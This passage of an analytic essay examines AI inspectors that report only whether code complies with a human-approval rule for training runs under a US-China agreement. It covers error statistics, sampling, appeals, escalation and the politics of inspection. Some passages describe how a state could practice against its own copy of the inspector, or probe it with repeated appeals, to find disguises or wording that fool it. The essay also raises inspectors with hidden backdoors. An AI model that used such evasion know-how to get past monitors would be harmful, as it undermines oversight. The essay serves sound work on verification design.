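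Models from different countries may make the same mistakes, because most of them learned from much of the same public code. Some developers also train their models on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation, and thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it has strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation. A distilled model could inherit the original's mistakes along with its skills. Before relying on a vote among models, the states would need to measure how often the candidates fail on the same code, since the developers' nationality is a poor guide to this.

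Inspectors that use different methods probably share fewer errors. One model could read the source code, another could run it and try to start an unapproved job, and a proof checker could check a proof about the program that controls the chips. Misleading comments in the code don't affect a proof checker, but the proof may rest on a bad definition of training, which a model that checks the program's purpose might catch.

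## False alarms, missed violations and disputes

Even a good AI inspector will sometimes report a violation that did not occur or miss one that did. Because it reports only whether the code complies, the verifying state cannot tell from the report alone whether the result is correct. How much the verifying state should trust the result depends on the inspector's error rates and on how likely a violation seemed beforehand.

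### What the verifying state learns from one bit

Suppose that before an inspection under the human-approval rule, the verifying state puts the chance of a violation at 5 percent. The inspector detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly accuses 1 percent of compliant states. These figures are only an illustration, but 10,000 such inspections would turn out roughly like this:

| Answer | State is violating | State is compliant | Total |
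|---|---|---|---|
| "Not compliant" | 450 | 95 | 545 |
| "Compliant" | 50 | 9,405 | 9,455 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

If 5 percent of 10,000 inspections involve a violation, an inspector that catches 90 percent of violations and clears 99 percent of compliant states will make 545 accusations. Of these, 450 are correct and 95, or about one in six, are false. A "not compliant" answer therefore raises the chance of a violation from 5 to about 83 percent, while a "compliant" answer lowers it to about 0.5 percent (50 in 9,455).

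The starting estimate strongly affects how likely a violation seems after the inspector's answer. If only one state in 1,000 were violating the rule, the same accusation would be right only 8 percent of the time. A suspicious government that starts with a 50 percent estimate of a violation would still put the chance at 9 percent after a "compliant" answer. Two governments can therefore agree on the error rates, receive the same answer and reach different conclusions.

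### A violation designed to pass

The 90 percent detection rate would come from tests in which engineers plant violations and count how many the inspector finds. A state that has practiced hiding violations from its own copy of the inspector would be harder to catch. If practice cuts the detection rate to 10 percent, a "compliant" answer lowers the estimated chance of a violation only from 5 to 4.6 percent.

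Baker and colleagues argue that a set of checks is about as good as its weakest member, because a rational violator will pick the check least likely to catch it. Suppose the AI inspector finds 90 percent of bypasses in submitted code, but other methods find only 30 percent of hidden datacenters. The chance of catching a violator is then close to 30 percent, unless a hidden datacenter costs too much to build.

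It would be more useful to measure the detection rate against a team with a copy of the inspector and plenty of time to practice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, recommends agreeing on the assumed attacks in advance and having independent groups repeat the tests. The testers would publish their conclusions and the remaining uncertainty but protect their methods, so that the results don't teach states how to cheat. Even this would probably overstate the detection rate, since a state may find a disguise that the team missed.

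### How many random checks are enough

In MIRI's design, the verifying state checks random samples of a datacenter's records. Let f be the share of records that involve a violation. A randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − f. If the choices are independent, n records are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives these figures for other sample sizes:

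| Records checked | Chance of a find if 1% violate | Chance of a find if 0.1% violate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

As a rule of thumb, n clean checks give 95 percent confidence that the violating share is below 3/n. This holds even for Cankaya's example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. But even a share of 0.1 percent, the limit that 3,000 clean checks would give, would be 17 million forbidden requests a day.

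Inspectors could check the human-approval rule by sampling hours of chip time. An unapproved run on 100 of 10,000 chips uses 1 percent of the chip-hours while it lasts, so 300 checks spread over that time would probably hit it. For a run on ten chips, inspectors would need 3,000 checks.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Every record is equally likely to be chosen, and the inspected state can't predict the choice.
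- The records cover all the computing, which means that there are no undeclared datacenters.
- Every check recognizes a violation when it sees one.
- No check accuses a compliant record.

If each check has an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation that is present, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, and about 600 are needed to get back to 95 percent. The odds are much worse if the misses have a common cause. If there is a 50 percent chance that the cheat's disguise fools the inspector every time, no number of checks can raise the chance of detection above 50 percent.

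False alarms can make the test useless. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 300 checks of a fully compliant state would produce at least one accusation about 95 percent of the time. An inspector that never errs would produce the same result for a state that violates the rule in 1 percent of its records.

### One false accusation a day

At 1,000 checks a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces an average of one false accusation a day. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads daily. At the same error rate, a million checks a day would produce 1,000 false accusations.

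To limit false accusations to one a year at 1,000 checks a day, the states would need an error rate of about 1 in 365,000. By the rule of thumb above, they could be confident of that rate only after running more than a million tests on compliant records without a mistake.

Random memory errors would cause few of these alarms. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one that found up to roughly 1 such error per billion hours of a device's operation and one that found up to roughly 30. If each of the 1,000 daily checks took one device an hour, even the higher rate would mean about one error in 90 years. Misjudgments by the inspector and badly kept records would probably cause far more false alarms.

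The states could watch the total number of alarms instead of reacting to each one. At 1,000 checks a day, a compliant datacenter would set off about 30 alarms in a 30-day month and rarely more than 45. If 1 percent of the work broke the rule and the inspector caught 90 percent of it, there would be about 300 alarms. Counting alarms this way could work for rules about a datacenter's routine business. But a single unapproved training run might add only a handful, too few to stand out from the usual 30, so under the human-approval rule somebody would have to investigate every alarm.

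### When the risk of exposure deters cheating

The verifying state doesn't have to catch every violation if the risk of exposure is enough to prevent most of them. Cankaya takes the assumption behind MIRI's design from a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a state that wants to stay hidden has reason to comply when:

chance of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain

If a state would gain 10 units of advantage by cheating and lose 50 if exposed, any chance of detection above 20 percent is enough to deter it. Even a fairly poor inspector might catch violations that often.

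The condition fails if a violator loses little by being exposed. If the loss is only 5 units, a gain of 10 outweighs it even when detection is certain. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its analysis stops at detection and does not specify what response would deter violations. A believable excuse also lowers the expected loss. If the inspector catches the cheat 90 percent of the time but other governments accept the evidence only one time in ten, the expected loss falls from 45 units to 4.5.

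The model also fails if a single successful violation is decisive. Daley considers the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would give a state a lasting advantage. If the gain were 1,000 units, a state might cheat even if it was sure to be caught. Timing matters too, because a state that has already trained and copied a forbidden AI model keeps the gain after exposure. The model does not describe a state that has decided to leave the agreement and no longer cares about staying hidden.

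### Appealing a verdict that comes without reasons

Rinberg proposes an appeals process that he developed mainly for audits of AI companies. He assumes that for every false accusation, some fact exists that would disprove it. The accused party has a fixed time to respond. It can supply context the model lacked, or propose a new question that the other side accepts as a fair test of the same point. The model evaluates the appeal inside the sealed environment, under prompts that both parties have signed, so neither party can use the appeal to extract data or widen the inspection.

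For example, if the submitted files omit the library that the scheduler uses to check signatures, the inspector might wrongly report that the scheduler bypasses the check. The inspected state could then submit the library, and the inspector would change its verdict. The library would have to match an earlier commitment, since otherwise the state could have written it after the accusation.

Rinberg thinks this process can resolve basically any dispute, so it is acceptable for the inspector to be oversensitive. That seems too optimistic for a treaty. If two states disagree about whether a standing approval counts as human approval, more facts won't settle it. An oversensitive inspector would also lead to many appeals.

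A dishonest party could appeal repeatedly to find wording that fools the model. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. To expose this, the sealed environment would record every rejected query, every appeal and its outcome in a public ledger whose entries nobody can alter. When an appeal succeeded, the model would add a few words about what changed, such as the correction of a misspelled name. Repeated failures in the ledger would distinguish a party that kept probing from an honest one that made an occasional quick correction.

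Even a few words in a ledger entry would reveal too much for a one-bit inspection, since five words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry 66 bits. A ledger used between states could therefore record only the type of event, and each entry would have to count toward the query budget. The ledger also would not include any failed attempts that a state makes at home on its own copy of the inspector.

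The verdict gives no reasons, but in Rowstron's protocol the inspected state receives the inspector's full reasoning in the encrypted report, so it knows what to contest. Because the auditor signs the hash chain's value at each step, the inspected state could show the verifying state only the disputed request and reply, with the signed values before and after. The verifying state would recompute a single hash to confirm that the exchange was genuine, without seeing the rest of the code. However, even if one file has a harmless explanation, another could still contain a bypass.

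The verifying state is in a weaker position, because after a successful appeal it sees "not compliant" change to "compliant" without learning why. It has a similar problem if the first answer is "compliant" but its intelligence agencies have evidence of a violation. It could ask for a second inspection by a different model and send its evidence directly into the sealed environment, where the inspected state couldn't read it. The inspection plan would have to provide for such requests.

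### Fault, misjudgment or cheating

When an appeal fails, the states still have to decide why the check failed, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A hash mismatch could result from a random hardware error, software that misjudged an unusual case, or cheating, and the mismatch doesn't show which. If the states excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, cheats will use that excuse, but if they treat every one as deliberate, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

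Some causes are fairly easy to identify by repeating the check. A random hardware error should disappear when another machine repeats the calculation, and a misjudgment may disappear when a different model reads the same file. But repetition can't show whether someone added a bypass on purpose, and it doesn't help with lost records. If disk failures normally destroy one record in 1,000, a state could delete that share of its records, choosing the incriminating ones, and blame disk failure.

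Cryptographers have studied how one party can prove that another cheated. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that in Aumann and Lindell's basic model, an honest party may notice cheating but can't convince a third party, such as a judge. It proposes a certificate that the honest party can publish and outsiders can check. This makes exposure more harmful to the cheater, so a smaller chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) adds protections for the accused. A party that merely stops responding must not count as a cheater, and a dishonest accuser must not be able to frame an honest party.

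Two states could use certificates to prove a narrow class of violations. For example, if the inspected state signs two different hashes for what it declares to be the same version of its scheduler, anyone can confirm the contradiction. But a signed verdict that some path through the code avoids human approval could still be wrong.

A treaty would also need a stricter rule for parties that stop responding, or a state could escape any accusation by unplugging the machine. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal a breach in itself. Other states could then respond to missing records without proving what the records contained.

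Cankaya wants the two states to test the system until they know its typical false alarms and what causes them. They would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The design does not specify those steps, partly because what counts as an investigation is a political question.

### A ladder of further disclosure

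Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly costly responses to ambiguous findings. Under the human-approval rule, these might look as follows:

| Step | What happens | What the inspected state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | A standing commission of experts asks why a job has no matching approval | An explanation |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors sample more records from the same datacenter and interview its staff | More verdicts about one site |
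| Longer answers | The AI inspector identifies the file or the part of the rule in dispute | Anything from a few bits to kilobytes |
| Human readers | The inspected state's own employees check the disputed code, then the verifying state's experts read it | Possibly all of the disputed code |
| Precautionary pause | The state switches off some or all of its declared AI chips during the investigation | Computing time |

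Partial penalties could follow, to discourage a state from building up a large violation out of many ambiguous ones. The third step already carries some risk because even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm, as Baker and colleagues warn.

Beyond these steps, the states could admit inspectors to the whole company. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to leading AI companies and letting them read internal communications and work logs. It presents this as something governments could do right away, without waiting for privacy-preserving technology. As a last resort after a failed one-bit inspection, this access would settle many questions about who approved a run, but it would expose most of what the one-bit answer was meant to keep secret.

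Someone also has to decide when a dispute moves to the next step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives this role to an executive council modeled on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The council could order more documentation, hold closed technical sessions and then rule on whether a violation had occurred. The draft acknowledges that AI may change too fast for these rulings to come in time.

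Delay could defeat the human-approval rule. If each of the first four steps took ten days, an unapproved 30-day training run would end before the verifying state's experts had finished reading the code. Daley therefore calls for a rapid challenge process. A pause would also give the experts more time, but it would work only on declared machines. Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour. At that price, 10,000 idle chips would cost $480,000 a day. Pausing only the disputed job would be cheaper.

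False alarms would also move compliant states up the ladder. Suppose there are 365 false alarms a year and each step resolves nine-tenths of the cases that reach it. About 37 cases a year would then go to a focused investigation, and three or four to longer answers. Roughly once every three years, people would read the disputed code of a compliant state. The verifying state might not mind, and could cause such cases deliberately if it had rigged the inspector.

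An annual quota on the more intrusive steps would limit this exposure. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate one in 1963, because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a technical expert and that each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. In the example above, false alarms alone could use up a quota of three longer answers a year, leaving none for a real violation.

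## Whether states would accept such inspections

Khrushchev's offer of three visits a year came to nothing, but both superpowers later accepted far more inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States kept thirty inspectors beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

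The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that inspectors could rely on physical measurements, which trained experts on either side could check for themselves. It argues that AI has no equivalent yet.

The missile inspections at Votkinsk are a better precedent for network taps than for reading code. Inspectors stood at the factory exit and checked what came out, so the factory did not have to show them how it built missiles. An AI inspector would read the code itself, although it could report only whether the code complies.

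Votkinsk was typical in that the two parties inspected each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The parties did the inspecting themselves in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in agreements between two states, but in only 53 percent of the mechanisms in agreements among many states. In another 26 percent of that second group, a body created by the treaty did the inspecting, and in 21 percent an existing outside organization did.

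States that inspected each other tended to get detailed access to particular items, while international inspectors could enter broader areas. A one-bit inspection fits the bilateral pattern because it examines an agreed set of files in depth. The database's ten clauses protecting satellites and other national means of surveillance from interference all come from bilateral treaties, as do its seven bans on concealment. An AI agreement could borrow both kinds of clause to help find hidden datacenters.

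However, the database contains only agreements that governments reached. It shows how states inspect once they have decided to, but not how many agreements failed because someone feared the inspectors. The agreements also average about three mechanisms each, so the mechanisms are not independent decisions.

### Official positions in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed mainly to hold talks, and neither has publicly endorsed inspection of code by people or by AI.

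At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's list of outcomes, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), does not mention inspections of AI. Before the meeting, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

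VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the incident channel was still not operating in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two sides would use their next talks, in Shenzhen, to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI systems. Shared test methods would help anyone building an AI inspector, but a government can share its methods without letting a rival test its models.

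After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua of Xi's more general wish that AI remain under human control.

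TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Negotiators would face much the same questions under the human-approval rule, but they would at least be dealing with datacenters. Harack and colleagues expect severe political resistance to verifying detailed rules about AI in weapons. The one AI restriction the two leaders reportedly agreed on is therefore among the hardest to inspect.

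### Requests from industry and researchers

AI developers have asked for more than their governments have offered. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools would make a slowdown possible if one became necessary. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. The statement does not commit them to opening their code to a foreign inspector.

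*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, examines what the United States and China might verify together. It first turns broad goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. It then discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which it treats as complementary. A one-bit inspection would draw on all three, because it combines an inspector that reads code, cryptographic evidence of what the inspector read, and monitoring equipment in the datacenter.

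Shih and colleagues stress that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others. They say that identifying arrangements both countries would accept will require more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry. The paper is evidence that researchers from both sides can work on the problem together, but it does not show that either government has adopted their ideas.

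### Why a government might agree

The most obvious attraction of such inspections is that less information leaves the country. According to Lawfare, computing on private data and disclosing only the result is a great improvement on sending people to look at sensitive material. A government that would never admit foreign engineers to its best AI laboratory might tolerate an AI inspector that can report only whether the code complies.

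A government may also accept inspections so that its rivals will be inspected too. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might continue. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to argue that any deal depends on each side being able to check the other. A believable report that a Chinese datacenter was compliant would address part of Vance's worry, but not the concern that China might have undeclared datacenters.

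Daley thinks a limited bargain is most plausible when neither state expects a temporary lead to last. Both would then benefit from early warning of the other's progress, because a surprise might force them into an expensive emergency program. They could keep competing and still want to know about large training runs.

Routine inspections would also have the diplomatic advantage of not requiring an accusation. Under existing treaties, a state usually has to accuse another to get a special inspection, called a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use this right when the suspect has a powerful friend. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. An AI inspector could go further and examine every declared datacenter on a fixed schedule.

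### Why it might refuse

An inspection would still carry risks for the inspected state even if the AI inspector reported only whether the code complies. The state would have to declare its datacenters, allow monitoring equipment on site and reveal something about how it organizes its computing. Daley warns that this kind of access could show how quickly a state can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

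Some secrets are harder to protect from inspectors than others. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no other use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may hold valuable commercial processes. A datacenter is as visible as a silo but as versatile as a fermenter, since a chatbot company and an intelligence agency may use the same chips on the same day. If a treaty exempts military computing, a state can hide a forbidden run there, but if the treaty includes it, the military will probably object.

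*Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggests a compromise for military systems such as drones. The owner divides the software into "verification zones", which inspectors may read, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. To check that a human decides when to fire, inspectors read only the code that controls the weapon and trace where its commands come from. If a command can come from a quarantine zone, they assume an AI could have sent it.

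This would suit the human-approval rule quite well. The scheduler and the program that checks signatures would form the verification zone, and the valuable training code would stay in quarantine. Any way for the quarantined code to start a run without passing the signature check would count as a violation. But developers would first have to separate the two kinds of code, which in practice are mixed together.

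Neither the United States nor China trusts the other's models. According to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that American models could turn software flaws into weapons against China's critical infrastructure, and singled out those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bessent has also called Chinese models dangerous. This distrust makes it harder to choose a model for the inspection, which both states must be able to download and examine. Most of the leading American models are closed, while China promotes open ones, so the candidates that the United States could examine most thoroughly would often be Chinese.

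American limits on chip exports to China raise a similar problem. In MIRI's design, the United States would place a computer cluster it trusts inside a Chinese datacenter. The most advanced chip available there under license is Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington would have to build its cluster from permitted chips or write an exemption for treaty equipment.

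An accusation without reasons may be worse than no accusation. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models and said Beijing was probably aware. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China called this groundless, even though the agencies had named the companies and the practice. An inspector that reported only "not compliant" would give the accused government less to answer and even less reason to admit anything.

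In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that the United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets online to help their companies. The agreement depended on the thief's intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge, and it soon collapsed. A rule about code avoids the need to judge intent if it counts even an accidental bypass as a violation.

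Kimmel also recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident in 2023, China's military did not answer a call on a crisis hotline. Inspections could stop just as suddenly. A state that wanted to break the human-approval rule could wait for a quarrel, suspend the inspections and carry out its training run before they resumed.

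### The view from Washington

The United States believes it is ahead, so it has the most to lose from a leak. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and he argues that regulation would help China overtake the United States. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump has also said he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements leave room for an agreement but give little indication of what it would contain.

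David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, objects to any deal partly because he thinks nobody could check compliance. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September. AI inspections would weaken that argument if they worked, but they wouldn't address the other American objection, that even a perfectly enforced limit might mean giving up a lead. Daley accepts that a state expecting a lasting, decisive advantage from its lead would have little reason to join.

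American companies do not all see it this way. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and want the United States to stay ahead, but both have called for cooperation with China on safety. Amodei has written that pacing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China", though he supports keeping advanced chips from China in the same essay.

### The view from Beijing

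That combination makes Beijing suspicious. Its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Kimmel thinks China may see a proposed deal on AI as a covert way to contain its rise. He notes that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind, which he regards as the stronger parallel to AI.

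A country that is behind might still want to slow the leader down. An inspection under the human-approval rule would apply to OpenAI as much as to DeepSeek. A social media account linked to Chinese state media has asked for something similar, writing that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies equally. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also said in September that the need for cooperation was growing.

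Chinese developers that publish their weights have less to fear from the theft of a finished model. They still keep much of their training code and data private, so an inspection of the scheduler would worry them for the same reason it worries American companies.

China also has some experience with inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the IAEA inspects the country's civil nuclear industry under treaty, alongside two Chinese agencies. But an international agency inspecting power plants is far less threatening than American engineers inspecting an AI laboratory. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues for proof of safety in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), which suggests the general idea has supporters in China, but an academic's article does not commit the government.

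### The view from smaller states

Most countries would not be the main target of an inspection and could not build an inspector of their own. Some still matter because they have chips, cloud services and datacenters that a developer could use to escape an agreement between the United States and China. For this reason, Daley treats such an agreement as a simplification and says a real one would need the cooperation of these other countries.

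A smaller state would have to rely on an inspector that someone else had built. If a superpower had built it, the state could run its own tests but might lack the experts to find a backdoor. An international body could examine the model for all its members, much as the OPCW approves equipment for chemical inspections.

Smaller states could also host the neutral datacenter that Harack and colleagues propose, but fewer states are staying neutral. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. In November, nine countries, including Singapore, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Some of these might otherwise have seemed suitable hosts. A country that signed could still host the datacenter, but China's negotiators would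 certainly bring up the declaration.

### When better monitoring creates new doubts

Daley's main argument is that progress in verification can make an agreement harder to reach. Better analysis helps the verifying state detect forbidden training, but also helps it learn other things from the same evidence. The inspected state therefore restricts the evidence it provides, which leaves more doubt about compliance. The verifying state then asks for more access, and the inspected state worries more about spying.

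A one-bit inspection breaks part of this cycle. If a datacenter receives one verdict a week, a year of verdicts can reveal at most 52 bits, however clever the rival's analysts become. Because the inspection question has nothing to do with training methods, nobody can extract a training method from those 52 answers.

The limit does not cover the equipment that connects the verdict to the running code. Daley expects a rival to learn how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of technical reports, and how reliable a country's computing is from patterns of chip failures. The number of hashes leaving a datacenter could show how busy it is, unless the taps send them at a constant rate. The rival can combine these clues with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and scientific papers, and may store everything to analyze again in five years with better AI. His objection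 is therefore weak against the compliance bit but much stronger against the taps, sensors and chip records that the bit depends on.

During the test-ban negotiations, scientists found that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was difficult, and nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed it would work as well as possible and called the treaty unverifiable. Supporters emphasized how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

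Opponents of a treaty could argue, for example, that the other state has practiced on its own copy of the AI inspector and found a way to disguise violations that works every time. No series of successful tests could disprove this. A verdict without reasons would also leave supporters with little to show a skeptical legislature.

To slow the cycle, Daley proposes that states measure what each part of the system reveals beyond the agreed answer, including after repeated questions and in combination with other data. He also proposes that they rely on the independent tests he recommends, which would make it harder for politicians to start a new technical controversy each time an agreement came close. He does not think this would remove the politics, and he considers it unproven that monitoring can separate the compliance signal from the secrets when the adversary is a state.

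### The case for going ahead anyway

AI Frontiers rejects the idea that secrecy must come first. It proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into AI companies, where they could direct AI agents to search company records and bring them anything suspicious. The inspectors could enforce rules such as a ban on AI systems starting training runs, which is similar to the human-approval rule.

It argues that inspections would add little exposure because the secrets already leak when employees move between companies, spies recruit insiders and hackers break in. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up by stealing its methods. On this view, the obstacle to inspections is a lack of political will.

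If AI Frontiers is right about the leaks, states have little need for an AI inspector that reports only whether the code complies, because they could send human inspectors now; if it is wrong, they need better technology before they can agree to inspections. Its evidence consists mostly of plausible weaknesses, not measurements of how much each country has already learned. Both governments also behave as if they had secrets worth protecting. The United States is unlikely to have accused six companies of copying American models if it thought the loss made no difference.

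Baker is more cautious. His study of nuclear arms control found that enough preparation could reduce the problems of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear negotiators managed successfully. He recommends building an incomplete system early and establishing the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want an agreement. Harack and colleagues reached a similarly hopeful conclusion about datacenters, despite starting from pessimistic assumptions.

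Verification also does not have to be perfect. Mittelsteadt cites a standard from Paul Nitze, a former American arms negotiator, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. A treaty on very large training runs might meet that standard even if a few small ones went undetected. The human-approval rule leaves less room for missed violations, because it also covers brief runs on a few dozen chips.

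### Who would build and run the inspector

Historical data suggest that states are more likely to accept inspections when each inspects the other. With AI inspectors, each state could supply a model, or the two states' engineers could choose and test one together.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of laboratories under bilateral agreements, while preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked with the same data, consider bilateral exchanges insufficient and want a new organization from the start, similar to the OPCW. It would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looks wrong. They expect a neutral body's findings to be harder to dismiss as politically motivated. In the treaty data, such bodies conducted 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, though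 they ran only 21 percent of all mechanisms.

Washington may not accept such a body. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had already found disagreement between the two governments over the role of the United Nations and similar organizations. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) tries to avoid this problem with a coalition led by the United States and China. Daley imagines a smaller, jointly governed technical office that would receive narrow records and ask for access when the records showed signs of a violation.

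Any of these bodies would struggle to hire senior AI engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspector would reduce the number of people needed to read code. But the people AI companies most want to employ would still be needed to search the inspector for backdoors, investigate its alarms and tell governments when to stop trusting it.

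The body would also have to work quickly. The procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have stayed largely the same since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. If two states took two years to approve a model as their inspector, it could be out of date before its first inspection. They would need to agree in advance on how to replace it, perhaps by setting a standard test that any new model has to pass.

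### Authority over private companies

Private companies own most of the code, so each state would need a law requiring its developers to keep records, submit files and admit the inspection equipment. Without one, a company could refuse an inspection that its government had promised.

Chinese regulators already have some of these powers. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that they can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. Newer guidance from a Chinese standards committee also mentions models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators, but it is not binding. No rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory during development. The binding duties apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, so they may not cover a system that a developer uses only to train its next model, which is where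 the human-approval rule matters most.

In the United States, Amodei has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each leading laboratory, with the same access as an employee. Zhao notes that this is not current regulation. Even if it became law, an American evaluator who reports to American officials would raise far fewer objections than a machine that reports to Beijing. Companies would probably want to know who pays if a treaty inspection leaks their code, and whether they can challenge a false alarm themselves or must wait for their government to do it.

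### Starting with code that does not matter

Scientists have sometimes tested verification methods long before their governments were ready to sign a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* names that experiment as a model for AI verification.

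Daley thinks two decades is too long to wait for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which each country could begin separately or through unofficial contacts. In the West, Amodo is building a pilot that reruns samples of work from a rack of Nvidia chips. It says a government-funded team is now trying to defeat Lucid Computing's equipment at that company's test site. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo and Lucid both develop verification technology, so they stand to benefit if it is adopted. Neither project involves a Chinese team.

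Countries could jointly test a one-bit inspection on a scheduler written for the trial, with no commercial or military value. A public program would be less suitable because the AI inspector might remember it from training. Each country's engineers would hide ways around human approval in some copies of the scheduler and leave the others clean. If the inspector caught all of 300 independently planted violations, the teams could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 1 percent of violations of that type. They would need a similar number of clean copies to estimate the false alarm rate.

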